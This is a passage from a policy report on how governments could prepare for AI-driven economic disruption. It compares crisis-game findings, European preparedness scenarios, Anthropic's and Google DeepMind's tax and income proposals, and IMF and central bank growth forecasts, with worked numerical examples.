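How serious this would be depends on timing. In the extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent, while economic growth rises to 15 percent a year. Total pay equals the labour share multiplied by output, so output has to grow by a third (60 / 45 = 1.33) before workers as a group earn as much as they did at the start. At 15 percent a year, that takes about two years. If jobs disappear before growth rises, tax revenue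 falls just as benefit claims peak. A government could borrow to cover the gap if lenders expected the growth to arrive.

### What players wanted ready

The economic games produced a list of capabilities and playbooks (plans written in advance) for a period in which economic stability, public trust in institutions and technical control of AI might all break down. Some of this preparation falls outside government. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combines observations from five RAND exercises with interviews and a literature review to identify what businesses and civil society could do under existing law.

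They suggest that employers, unions and charities plan for job changes, pay for retraining and help local communities withstand shocks. Professional bodies could give the public reliable information about what AI is doing. Large AI developers could set up separate risk departments with a formal way to raise alarms. A smaller firm that only uses AI could start with a named executive in charge, a list of its AI systems and a procedure that lets a person overrule those systems in important cases. Insurers, investors and big customers could reward safer developers by writing safety conditions into their contracts.

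These measures cost little and need no new law, but they would do little about mass unemployment. Retraining helps only if there are jobs to retrain for. A charity can support a town after a factory closes, but it cannot replace the wages of a fifth of a country's office workers, so the state would have to provide the large sums.

### How much the games prove

The warning about jobs is weak evidence about the economy, even though players gave it in nearly every game. RAND wrote the scenarios to model AI causing severe disruption, so players who accepted a scenario had already accepted most of the warning. The 26 games also used only two scenarios, which makes them closer to two experiments repeated many times than to 26 separate ones. The repetition shows that different groups react alike to the same scenario, but it cannot show that the scenario is likely.

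People who agree to spend two hours playing an AGI crisis game may take the danger more seriously than their colleagues do. A game also removes most of the obstacles to action, because players don't have to win a vote or find the money.

Girven defends the games on the grounds that they aim at preparedness and do not try to predict the future. By that standard, the most useful findings are about missing capabilities, because anyone can check them outside the game. If Washington has no team that can test a company's claim within days, that is true however improbable the game's script. Games are also good at exposing disagreements over who is in charge, which a written plan can hide.

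RAND has also run crisis games with people who would make the real decisions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis. Their reactions are better evidence of what a government would do than those of a mixed group of experts, though three exercises are a small sample.

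RAND could learn more by changing one thing at a time. For example, it could run Economic Crisis with jobs disappearing over six months for half the groups and over six years for the other half. Requests made in both halves would be worth meeting at either speed, while requests made only by the six-month groups would depend on the speed of the shock. CFG tried to answer a similar question without players.

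### Five futures for Europe

In early 2026, CFG's *AI Preparedness* set out twenty policies that European governments could adopt without knowing how AI will develop. CFG tested the policies against five scenarios, to which it assigned no probabilities.

| Future | What happens | Options CFG calls "critical" or "essential" there |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress slows as data runs short and AI agents stay unreliable | 1 |
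| Big AI | Progress continues at its present pace, and a few firms control the best systems | 6 |
| Arms Race | The United States and China compete, and both restrict exports | 12 |
| Diplomacy | A serious incident, or strong evidence of danger, leads governments to agree on safety rules | 3 |
| Takeoff | AI fully automates its own research | 8 |

In the Takeoff scenario, the feedback loop of AI speeding up its own research runs at full strength. CFG expects material conditions to improve dramatically, while people find it harder to oversee systems they no longer understand.

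CFG began with more than forty proposals, many from an earlier report that had called for a European preparedness plan. Seven staff members independently rated each proposal from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty of implementation. They then described how it would perform in each future, stated how confident they were in recommending it and chose their ten favourites. CFG kept the twenty proposals that did well across the futures, with extra weight for confidence and top-ten votes. If three or more evaluators saw a serious risk in a particular future, CFG flagged the proposal as potentially controversial but did not automatically reject it.

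Three of the twenty show how the ratings differ.

| | Hire AI experts into government | Protect national tax bases | Make industries ready for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Very urgent | Urgent | Urgent |
| Political feasibility | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Difficulty | High | High | Moderate |
| Plateau | Valuable | Lower urgency | Useful |
| Big AI | Important | Important | Most valuable |
| Arms Race | Essential | Important | Important |
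| Diplomacy | Vital | Useful | Helps in negotiations |
| Takeoff | Essential | Critical | Less relevant |

Hiring experts does well in every scenario because officials always have to judge technical claims. CFG's cautionary example is a Dutch scientific council that spent three and a half years on a 500-page report about AI and public values. The report was published three weeks before ChatGPT came out and does not mention language models. By contrast, the British government recruited staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for its AI Security Institute within months by offering higher pay and skipping the usual procedures.

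Making industries ready for AI would mean, for example, automating factories and collecting the data that AI needs to run them. European firms would then have factories and data that AI companies could not easily do without. That leverage is most useful if a few foreign companies dominate the market. In the Takeoff scenario, however, automation might advance so fast that AI companies no longer needed these partners.

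### What holds up, and what pays off only in Takeoff

Seven of the options are rated at least "valuable" in all five futures: hiring experts, a single European capital market, special zones where companies can build data centres quickly, AI-powered cyber defence, AI safety research, less dependence on imported energy and materials, and a joint AI research institute modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

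Several of these proposals would make sense even without AI. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness had already called for a capital market union and cheaper energy. A government that adopts them therefore loses little if AI advances less than expected. But the scenario test also adds little to the case for them, and decades of failed attempts to create a European capital market suggest that the obstacle was not a lack of good arguments.

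CFG required every option on the list to be useful in several futures, but the plan to protect tax bases comes closest to being useful only in Takeoff. CFG sees two threats to revenue. If an American voice agent replaces a European call centre, the income moves abroad. If domestic companies replace workers with AI, income moves from wages to profits, which European countries often tax less. Governments might then be tempted to ban AI from certain jobs, which CFG calls a trap because firms elsewhere would use AI freely and take the business. It wants finance ministries to plan while labour markets are stable, but it proposes no particular tax and admits there may be no easy solution.

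Four other options matter less in Takeoff than in the other scenarios: partnerships with countries such as Canada and Japan, simpler digital regulation, flexible research agencies and the AI-ready industries. CFG doubts, for instance, that diplomacy could keep pace with the technology.

### Is a robust policy good enough?

A policy is robust if it gives acceptable results in every future under consideration. There are several ways to define robustness, and they can lead to opposite choices. For example, suppose two policies cost the same. The first brings a benefit of 2 in each of CFG's five futures, while the second brings 20 in Takeoff and nothing in the other four.

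| | Benefit in Takeoff | Benefit in each other future | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Second policy | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Regret is the difference between a policy's result in a given future and the better policy's result in the same future. A government that wants the best worst-case result chooses the first policy. One that wants to keep its largest regret small chooses the second, because that policy falls short by at most 2, while the first falls short by 20 in Takeoff. One that wants the best average result has to estimate the probability of Takeoff, and should choose the second policy if that probability is above 10 percent.

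CFG uses no formula, but because it requires options to have value in several futures, it would keep the first policy and drop the second. Its list is therefore probably too weak for the extreme case. For example, none of its twenty options would support the fifth of cognitive workers who are unemployed in Korinek and colleagues' scenario. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* compares 24 labour, welfare and tax policies across levels of disruption, from mild to a world with almost no paid work. Its "least regret" strategy instead centres on a negative income tax, which tops up low earnings and so pays out more as more people lose their jobs.

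The ratings are rough, and CFG itself describes them as indicative. All seven evaluators worked for CFG, and the study gives one rating for each option without showing how much they disagreed. The study rates six options as very urgent, including hiring experts and protecting AI models against misuse. Its conclusion also lists six measures that cannot wait, but it replaces those two with simpler regulation and a stronger position in semiconductors, both rated one level lower.

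A more serious problem is that the evaluators scored the options one at a time, a method that does not capture how the options depend on one another. CFG warns governments against picking only a few, because each relies on others. For instance, the joint research institute needs the data centres, and Europe cannot use its strength in chip-making equipment as leverage while it depends on rivals for energy. If half the list achieves much less than half the benefit, a minister can learn little from an option's rating about what it would do alone.

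The best defence of CFG's approach is that capacity takes years to build, and a takeoff would not allow that much time. Permits for a European data centre can take more than 48 months, and a security clearance for a newly hired expert takes 6 to 18 months. The tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues calculated would take only about 17 months. A government that waited until it was sure of Takeoff would start too late to build anything, so it would have to rely on whatever it had already built for other reasons. Ministers can also vote for robust options, such as a cyber defence budget, without agreeing on whether to expect a plateau or an explosion.

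This defence justifies adopting robust options first, but not stopping there, because preparing for an extreme future is much easier than living through one. It takes a few officials some months to draft a law that would pay displaced workers an income, and the law can stay dormant until a trigger, such as a set unemployment rate, is met. A government can therefore fund the first policy in the table and still prepare the second at little expense.

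Crisis games could show whether such preparations would work. A finance ministry could run the same economic crisis with two groups of officials, giving only one group a finished tax and income plan. If that group acted sooner or avoided the mistake of banning AI from certain jobs, the plan would have been worth its modest cost. If both groups behaved alike, the ministry would know that it needed a different plan or that something other than the lack of a plan was holding its officials back.

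## Tax and income plans that scale with job losses

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". They warned that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes their request that leaders "build the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to make AI complement people. According to the accompanying announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), they also want more research on AI's economic effects. The organisers included Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, who worked on the scenarios and growth estimates described earlier.

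Almost 2,000 people signed the statement within days. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists Paul Krugman on the left and Tyler Cowen on the right among the signers. The statement does not propose a tax, so people who disagree about nearly every tax could sign it. The newsletter Platformer, quoted in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), asked what anyone should do about the warning.

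Two AI companies have given more detailed answers. In June, Anthropic published a plan that ties measures to the US unemployment rate, and in July, Google DeepMind released a comparison of policies.

### Anthropic's three levels

Anthropic (2026) uses unemployment as its main trigger because governments measure it regularly and most people understand it. The US rate was 4.3 percent when the plan appeared (Fortune, 2026), so the plan's lowest level roughly describes current conditions.

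| Unemployment | Measures | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Investment accounts for all; wage insurance; easier entry to licensed jobs; training grants; better job matching; tax credits for firms that retrain staff | Government money; shares in AI companies for some of the accounts |
| About 10 percent | Automatic extension of unemployment insurance; aid for the worst-hit industries; monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out; rules to slow displacement | Existing programmes; no new tax named |
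| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support; more public jobs in care and teaching; possibly a basic income or a public wealth fund | Borrowing in a sudden slump; otherwise new taxes, perhaps on capital gains, consumption or AI use |

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. If it covered half the lost pay, someone who went from $60,000 to $40,000 would receive $10,000 a year for a limited time. US evidence suggests wage insurance pays for itself, because people return to work sooner, claim less unemployment benefit and pay more income tax. Anthropic acknowledges that Canadian and German studies were less encouraging.

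The 10 percent level relies on unemployment insurance, which already reaches displaced workers. Since 1970, the United States has had a programme that extends benefits in downturns, but its triggers can act late, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. During the pandemic, many states took months to make benefit changes on old computer systems and paid out billions of dollars in error. Anthropic therefore wants governments to modernise these systems now and set up a small unit to track AI's effects on each industry.

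At this level the company would also support regulating how fast firms replace workers. The rules would have to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others.

At the highest level, benefits would gradually stop depending on a person's former pay and move towards a common minimum. Some earlier measures could then do harm. A tax credit for keeping staff, for example, makes sense while an economy recovers from a shock, but at this level it would tie income more closely to employment just as jobs were disappearing. Anthropic expects to phase such measures out.

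The framework's proposals for the two lower levels are concrete enough for a legislature to start drafting. For the highest level, Anthropic lists possible taxes and benefits but is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". The technology site Gizmodo called the whole framework "a concept of a plan", which is fair only for that highest level.

### How Google DeepMind compared policies

*Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay by the DeepMind economists Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas, evaluates eleven policies on four criteria: how well a policy protects people's living standards (welfare), how much power it leaves them as citizens (agency), whether a government could introduce and run it (feasibility), and whether it remains useful if AI develops differently from how the policy's designers expected (durability). These criteria can conflict. For example, a generous state payment might protect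 welfare but make people dependent on whichever party controls its level.

The research paper of the same title widens the comparison to 24 policies and uses multiple AI agents to evaluate them. Automation makes a comparison this large practical, since rating 24 policies on four criteria in five scenarios would take 480 judgements, which is a lot to ask of a human panel.

But the agents' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among human experts. Agents that run on the same model share its training data and its mistakes, so ten of them may provide no more evidence than one. They may also favour policies that economists have praised in print for decades, such as the negative income tax, which Milton Friedman popularised in the 1960s. DeepMind could test for these problems by repeating the ratings with other companies' models and with economists who had not seen the first results.

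*Economic Policy for AGI* recommends a phased "least regret" strategy that combines a negative income tax with public support for chosen industries. Regret here means how much worse a policy does than the best available one. A negative income tax can keep regret small in many futures because payments rise when people's earnings fall and shrink when they recover.

### How a negative income tax works

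The government guarantees an amount G to people with no earnings and withdraws a fraction t of each dollar they earn:

payment = G − t × earnings

The payment reaches zero when earnings equal G / t, the guarantee divided by the withdrawal rate. If the guarantee is 15,000 dollars and the payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, support ends at earnings of 30,000 dollars.

| Earnings | Payment | Total income |
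|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 20,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 30,000 |

Someone who loses a $50,000 job and can't find another qualifies for $15,000 a year without any official declaring a crisis. A million such losses would add $15 billion a year to public spending. Spending would fall again if the jobs came back.

A basic income of 15,000 dollars for everyone, combined with a 50 percent tax on the first 30,000 dollars of earnings, would leave each person with the same total as a negative income tax that pays 15,000 dollars to people with no earnings and 50 cents less for each dollar earned. The difference is mostly administrative. A basic income sends money to everyone and collects much of it back, while a negative income tax pays only the balance but requires the government to know what people earn. Tax offices often learn this after the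 end of the year, so the government would need monthly payroll data to pay people in time.

At a withdrawal rate of 30 cents per dollar earned, people keep more of their earnings, but support continues up to 50,000 dollars and costs much more. At 80 cents, support stops at 18,750 dollars, but a low-paid job is hardly worth taking. Early experiments in the United States and Canada suggested that guaranteed payments reduced work, especially among married women with children. Later re-estimates of the effect were much smaller, and some were not statistically significant. The effect would also matter less in an economy that was short of jobs rather than workers.

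A 15,000-dollar income guarantee would be little help to a lawyer who used to earn 200,000 dollars and has a mortgage based on that salary. Unemployment insurance helps more for the first few months because it depends on former pay. A country could therefore combine the two companies' plans, starting with Anthropic's extended insurance and letting it decline to a guarantee of the kind DeepMind favours.

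### Why the tax base shrinks

As job losses grow, these plans pay out more while taxes on labour, the main source of US federal revenue, bring in less. Wenger cites an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. Lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals would be hit hardest, and they pay a large share of income tax.

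When labour is taxed at a higher rate than capital, a fall in the labour share reduces tax revenue per dollar of output. Suppose a government collects 30 percent of labour income and 15 percent of capital income, and workers receive 60 of every 100 dollars of output. Revenue is 60 × 0.30 + 40 × 0.15 = 24 dollars. If the labour share falls to 45 percent, as in the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, revenue falls to 45 × 0.30 + 55 × 0.15 = 21.75 dollars.

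Output would have to grow by about 10 percent to restore the original revenue, which would take about eight months at 15 percent annual growth and more than three years at 3 percent. This supports the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that fast growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity (quoted in Hogg 2026, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*), but only if the growth comes at the same time as the job losses. The calculation also leaves out the cost of supporting the people who lost their jobs.

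According to Wenger, how much revenue the US government would lose depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether companies charge monopoly prices for AI. If AI companies charge monopoly prices, some of the money that employers save on wages becomes profit for those companies, and corporate tax collects part of it. Under strong competition, more of the savings reach customers as lower prices, and the United States has no national sales tax to collect a share when customers spend that money elsewhere.

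### Taxes on consumption, capital and computing

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) analyse taxation in two stages. In the first, AI replaces workers, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Taxes on consumption can then replace taxes on wages, because people pay them whether their money comes from a job, shares or a benefit. Every G7 country except the United States already has a value-added tax, as Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) points out. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so the tax takes a larger share from them unless the government returns the money through a scheme such as a negative income tax.

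In the second stage, AI systems themselves use a growing share of resources. If a company keeps reinvesting its AI profits in more data centres to run more AI, much of the output never reaches consumers. The government would then have to tax capital or computing directly.

Such a tax can discourage investment, and how much depends on its design. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish the normal return, which an investor needs to go ahead, from rent, which is anything above that. Suppose investors need 10 percent, and one data centre would earn 30 percent and another 12 percent. A 50 percent tax on the whole return leaves 15 percent and 6 percent, so nobody builds the second one. The same rate applied only to rent leaves 20 percent and 11 percent, so investors build both. The normal return is hard to establish, though, because an AI company can always argue that its risks justify a higher one.

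A token tax is simpler to collect. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models at the point of sale. A fixed charge would become a larger share of the price as AI prices fall. If the cost of a given level of performance falls 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, a charge worth 10 percent of the price today would be 63 percent of the price in two years. A percentage charge avoids this, but its revenue falls with the price unless use grows quickly enough. When a company runs its own model, there is no sale to tax, so the government would have to estimate the company's use.

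### What recent models recommend

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, survey these proposals in a single framework. They write output as

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

where K is physical capital, including chips and robots, H is human thinking, and G combines human and AI thinking into instructions for the machines. Machines and instructions need each other. Once AI can supply all the instructions, they become plentiful, and the machines that carry them out become the scarce input.

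Scarce inputs earn the larger share of income. Suppose machines and instructions each initially earn half of income and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. If the supply of instructions then grows tenfold while the stock of machines only doubles, the machines' share rises to 83 percent. Growiec and co-authors expect this share to approach 100 percent, though it would stop rising if investment in machines caught up.

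Wealth is much more concentrated than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything, US income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and ownership of listed shares above 0.9. Growiec and colleagues therefore conclude that only policies aimed at the ownership of physical capital or the income from it would reduce inequality for long. They favour either universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in capital, or a basic income paid from capital taxes and linked to capital income.

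The paper's conclusion covers what to tax but not how heavily. Its model deliberately leaves out how households save and how firms compete, so it cannot be used to estimate how high a capital tax could go before it reduced investment. If growth is limited mainly by the supply of chips, a badly designed tax on chips would restrict that supply.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a case in which slowing automation would be useful. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings in wages, but the loss of that worker's spending is shared among many firms. If the worker spends $30,000 less, spread evenly over a hundred firms, the employer loses only $300 in sales. Each firm therefore automates more than is good for firms as a group. In this model, a tax on automation fully corrects the problem. Retraining and employee share ownership partly correct it, while a basic income or a tax on capital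 income supports people without changing any firm's decision to automate.

The result depends on displaced workers staying poor. If they soon find similar pay, their spending recovers and an automation tax has little to correct. Introduced today, with unemployment low, the tax would mostly slow useful investment. It becomes easier to defend as people take longer to find work, so it is better to set a trigger for the tax than to introduce it now.

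### Public ownership

A government can also own part of the capital instead of taxing it. Norway and Alaska already pay for public spending or dividends from funds built on oil money, and both Anthropic and Growiec and colleagues discuss versions for AI. A fund that pays out 4 percent of its value each year would need 375,000 dollars of assets per person to provide the 15,000-dollar guarantee. An individual account opened with 5,000 dollars and growing at 7 percent a year would hold about 9,800 dollars after ten years, or about eight months of the guarantee. Anthropic concedes that its accounts grow too slowly to make up for permanent job losses that happen soon.

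Public ownership is more useful as insurance. Shares in AI companies and chip makers would probably rise most if AI took over most paid work. A public fund that bought them beforehand would gain when income tax revenue fell, while a government that waited would pay the higher price. If AI fell short of expectations, the fund would lose money, but workers would still have jobs and pay taxes.

The form of ownership affects who controls the money. A legislature can cut a basic income in any budget, whereas people who own shares outright can sell them or vote with them. Some would sell early and have nothing left when they needed the money. A state that depends on AI profits may also be slower to regulate the companies that produce them.

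### Is unemployment a timely trigger?

The unemployment rate can understate job losses because it counts only people who are looking for work. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI gradually reduces the number of US workers by 6 percent and all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Unemployment rises by only 2 percentage points because many people stop looking for work. That would raise the rate from 4.3 percent, its level in June 2026, to 6.3 percent, still well below Anthropic's 10 percent level.

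Pay may also fall before jobs disappear. Imas, who co-wrote DeepMind's essay, concludes from separate research that AI will probably affect wages before employment. In the middle scenario of an economic model that Anthropic released in 2026, AI raises US output by 8.3 percent by 2030 and employment in cognitive occupations falls by 3.9 percent, yet unemployment reaches only 4.6 percent. Actual unemployment could be higher in such a case because, as Fortune (2026) notes, the model covers only what the economy can produce and leaves out the spending lost when people lose their income.

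Job losses that AI didn't cause can also set off the trigger. US unemployment reached 10 percent in 2009 and passed 14 percent in 2020, and AI caused neither. Longer unemployment benefits would have been right both times, but limits on automation would have been useless.

A government could reduce both errors by giving each measure its own trigger. Income support could depend on the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job, which also falls when people stop looking for work. New capital taxes could depend on the labour share. Anthropic recommends watching participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share, but it doesn't set trigger levels for them. A negative income tax avoids much of the problem because it responds to each person's earnings and doesn't need a national statistic to trigger it.

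### If the jobs do not disappear

Economists disagree about whether AI will cause large job losses. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists a month before the July statement, eight expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains. The estimate that Wenger cites, 10 to 15 percent of hours over 15 years, averages 1 percent a year or less. At that pace, many workers in shrinking occupations would retire and young people would train for other work.

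Dynan and colleagues note that AI might have only small effects on productivity, jobs and inequality. Public resistance could slow its adoption, or AI could resemble earlier inventions, which arrived over 150 years of fairly steady growth in output per person. If the effects are small, government budgets would face no significant new problem.

*Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (Bruenig, 2026) argues that new plans are unnecessary even if unemployment is high, because rich countries already support children, pensioners and carers who have no wages, and more productive technology makes this easier to afford. Governments do know how to pay people who do not work, but many fund these payments by taxing people who do, so the case against new plans is stronger for benefits than for revenue.

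The plans differ in what they would cost if AI changed little. Faster benefit systems and better labour statistics are useful in any recession. A negative income tax would cost money from the first year, because millions of people already earn less than 30,000 dollars. A government that wants to reduce poverty anyway would have little reason to regret that spending. One that wants only insurance against AI could pass the law with a low guaranteed income that rises automatically if labour's share of national income falls.

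### Plans written by AI companies

Anthropic and DeepMind both stand to gain from the technology whose effects they propose to manage, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published its framework. Its proposals are more precise about benefits than about who would pay for them. Letting public investment accounts hold shares in AI companies would spread the gains, but it would also create millions of new buyers for those shares. DeepMind's preferred policy, a negative income tax, similarly specifies who receives money but not whose taxes would rise.

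Some evidence suggests that the AI companies' proposals are not purely selfish. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that taxes on computing or tokens would reduce its own revenue, but still called for serious study of them. Amodei has suggested funding a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* commits 350 million dollars to policy research and a fellowship programme. OpenAI has asked for higher taxes on profits and a tax on automated labour, according to City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’*, although OpenAI's customers that replace their staff might pay much of the tax on automated labour.

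Outside opinion is also less independent than the number of signatures on the July statement suggests. Korinek, who helped organise it and co-wrote the analysis of consumption and capital taxes, is on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic. Growiec and colleagues, who had Polish public research funding, are more definite about who should pay, naming the owners of chips, robots and other capital. A legislature could hold the companies to their general promises by putting the benefit and its funding in the same law, so that one trigger raises both the guarantee and the tax on AI profits.

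## Official forecasts: the IMF, central banks and the International Energy Agency

Any plan that links taxes and benefits to growth needs a growth figure. Most governments take this figure from a baseline forecast, the central projection on which an official body bases its advice or budget. The baselines published in autumn 2026 include a modest gain from AI. If growth turns out much faster, a government that relied on them could misjudge its tax revenue, debt, interest rates and the size of the power grid it needs.

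### Half a percentage point

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy and lends to governments in difficulty, expects AI to raise growth in two ways. Companies are already spending heavily on data centres, which adds to demand. Later, AI should make firms more productive. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, estimates in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026) that higher productivity could raise growth by about "half a percentage point annually over the next decade". If the world economy would otherwise grow by 3 percent a year, the extra half point would make it about 5 percent larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. Finance ministries would welcome a gain of this size, but few would need to redesign their tax systems because of it.

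In October, the IMF forecast world growth of 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027. Its July forecast for 2026 was 3.0 percent, and Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, attributes the small improvement largely to investment in AI infrastructure. A ministry can learn little about productivity from this, because building a data centre adds to output whether or not the centre ever earns a profit.

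The gains are also narrow. Thirty-two economies now account for 95 percent of world growth, down from 54 in April, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the IMF assumes the boom in AI demand will moderate.

Anton Korinek, the economist behind several of the scenarios and tax proposals described earlier, presented a very different picture to the Bank of England in June. *Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026) lists the symptoms of an economic take-off in rough order. First, money, chips, talent and energy flow into the AI sector. Science then speeds up in other fields and intellectual work loses value relative to other things, with rapid economic growth coming last.

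That order would make national output a late signal, as the growth models also suggested. Suppose an AI sector makes up 1 percent of the economy and doubles in size every year, while everything else grows by 2 percent. In the first year the sector adds one percentage point to growth, which a forecaster could mistake for an ordinary good year. By the fourth year it adds about seven points. Korinek and Patrick McKelvey have therefore tried to measure the "AI economy" separately, counting all AI output as part of it and treating energy and chips as imports from the "human" economy.

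### From a forecast to a budget and an interest rate

To build a budget baseline, a forecasting office projects output, prices, employment and interest rates under current law. It applies tax rates to the projected wages, profits and spending, multiplies benefits by the expected number of claimants, and adds the interest on public debt. This gives a projected deficit for each year, against which the legislature measures the cost of each new bill. An error in the growth forecast affects almost every line of the baseline.

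Central banks need forecasts because a change in interest rates can take a year or more to have its full effect on prices. Economists often summarise their decisions with the Taylor rule:

policy rate = r* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − target) + 0.5 × output gap

The neutral rate, r*, is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates the economy nor slows it. (It is unrelated to r, the returns to research effort.) The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can produce without pushing up inflation. If r* is 1 percent, inflation is at its 2 percent target and the output gap is zero, the rule gives a policy rate of 3 percent.

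AI could lead a central bank to set its interest rate too high or too low. If AI raised both potential and actual output by 4 percent, a bank that missed the rise in potential output would wrongly see a 4 percent output gap and set its rate at 5 percent, needlessly putting people out of work. If a rush to build data centres instead raised r* from 1 to 4 percent, a bank still using the old figure would set its rate at 3 percent when the rule called for 6, and inflation would rise.

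Korinek expects AI to push r* in both directions. Investment in AI would raise it because companies would want to borrow more, while job losses would lower it because worried workers would save more. The size of the second effect depends on household finances. Korinek also argues that interest rates are poorly suited to helping workers whom AI displaces, because a rate cut reaches the whole economy, including companies that are already investing heavily. A government can instead send money to the people who lost their jobs, leaving the central bank to concentrate on inflation and overall demand.

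Unemployment may become a poor guide to inflation. If machines do most of the work, an economy can have many people without jobs and still produce all it can. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) suggests that central banks may instead need to track how intensively firms use their chips and robots.

In the extreme case where machines can do all the work, Korinek's keynote gives the neutral rate as r* = A − δ. A is what machines produce in a year as a share of their value, and δ is the share of that value they lose each year through wear and obsolescence. If A were 30 percent and δ 15 percent, the neutral rate would be 15 percent, far above any current central bank forecast.

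### What a second scenario would add

In spring 2026, when no single central path was credible, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* replaced its usual baseline with a "reference forecast", which assumed a short war in the Middle East, and added scenarios in which the war lasted longer or spread. The IMF could also publish a reference forecast and alternative scenarios for AI.

In *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, IMF economists Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) describe an exercise in which about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts discussed two five-year scenarios. In both, AI becomes able to do a wide range of intellectual and manual work by the early 2030s. In one, regulation, public resistance and shortages of skills and infrastructure slow its adoption. In the other, called "runaway diffusion", firms adopt it quickly across the economy,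 job losses come early, and households that lose their income default on loans, which weakens the banks. The economists conclude that policymakers cannot assume any single baseline for AI. Their views are their own, not the IMF's. The results are qualitative, so a budget office would still have to turn them into numbers.

Such an office could use the growth figures in RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), which compares a world where AI only assists people with one where autonomous AI agents can replace workers and researchers. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of 2025 to 2045, each with a different random draw of the uncertain inputs. Without AI, the modelled economy grows by 1.8 percent a year, close to the long-term projections of the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for the US Congress.

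| Assumption | Yearly growth | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8 percent | 1.20 times the start |
| Assistive AI | 2.0 percent | 1.22 times |
| No AI, plus Georgieva's half point | 2.3 percent | 1.26 times |
| Autonomous AI, median simulation | 4.6 percent | 1.57 times |
| Autonomous AI, average | 5.8 percent | 1.76 times |

The IMF's forecast of half a percentage point is higher than RAND's forecast for assistive AI and much lower than RAND's forecast for autonomous AI. Even RAND's average for autonomous AI is far below the 30 percent annual growth that economists often call explosive.

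On average, autonomous AI made the economy of 2045 about 3.7 times as large as it would have been without AI. A few extreme simulations pull that average up, so it is a poor basis for a budget. An economy that grew at the median rate would be only about 1.7 times as large. In 2 percent of the simulations, autonomous AI produced slightly slower growth than assistive AI. Sytsma also assumes that the agents are safe and that the transition costs nothing, and the model has no limit on electricity. The number of agents that a given amount of computing power can run and the share of output that goes into new computing hardware explained most of the difference between the autonomous and assistive scenarios. Official statisticians could measure the hardware share now.

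A useful scenario also has to specify who receives the income. In the earlier tax example, revenue was 24 percent of output when workers received 60 percent of income, and 21.75 percent when they received 45 percent. If an economy with an output of 1,000 billion dollars grew at 1.8 percent a year and kept the old labour share, revenue in ten years would be 287 billion. With 4.6 percent growth and the lower labour share, revenue would be 341 billion, which is 19 percent higher, although the economy would be 31 percent larger. Revenue would be lowest, at 260 billion, if the labour share fell but growth stayed at 1.8 percent, and a ministry that prepared only for faster growth would miss this case.

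### Why fast growth should raise interest rates

The fast-growth scenario would also need its own interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term rates should rise as soon as people expect AI to bring rapid growth. People prefer fairly steady living standards, so someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save today and some reason to borrow. When many people save less and borrow more, lenders can charge higher rates.

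A standard equation, the Ramsey rule, expresses this as

r = ρ + θg + m

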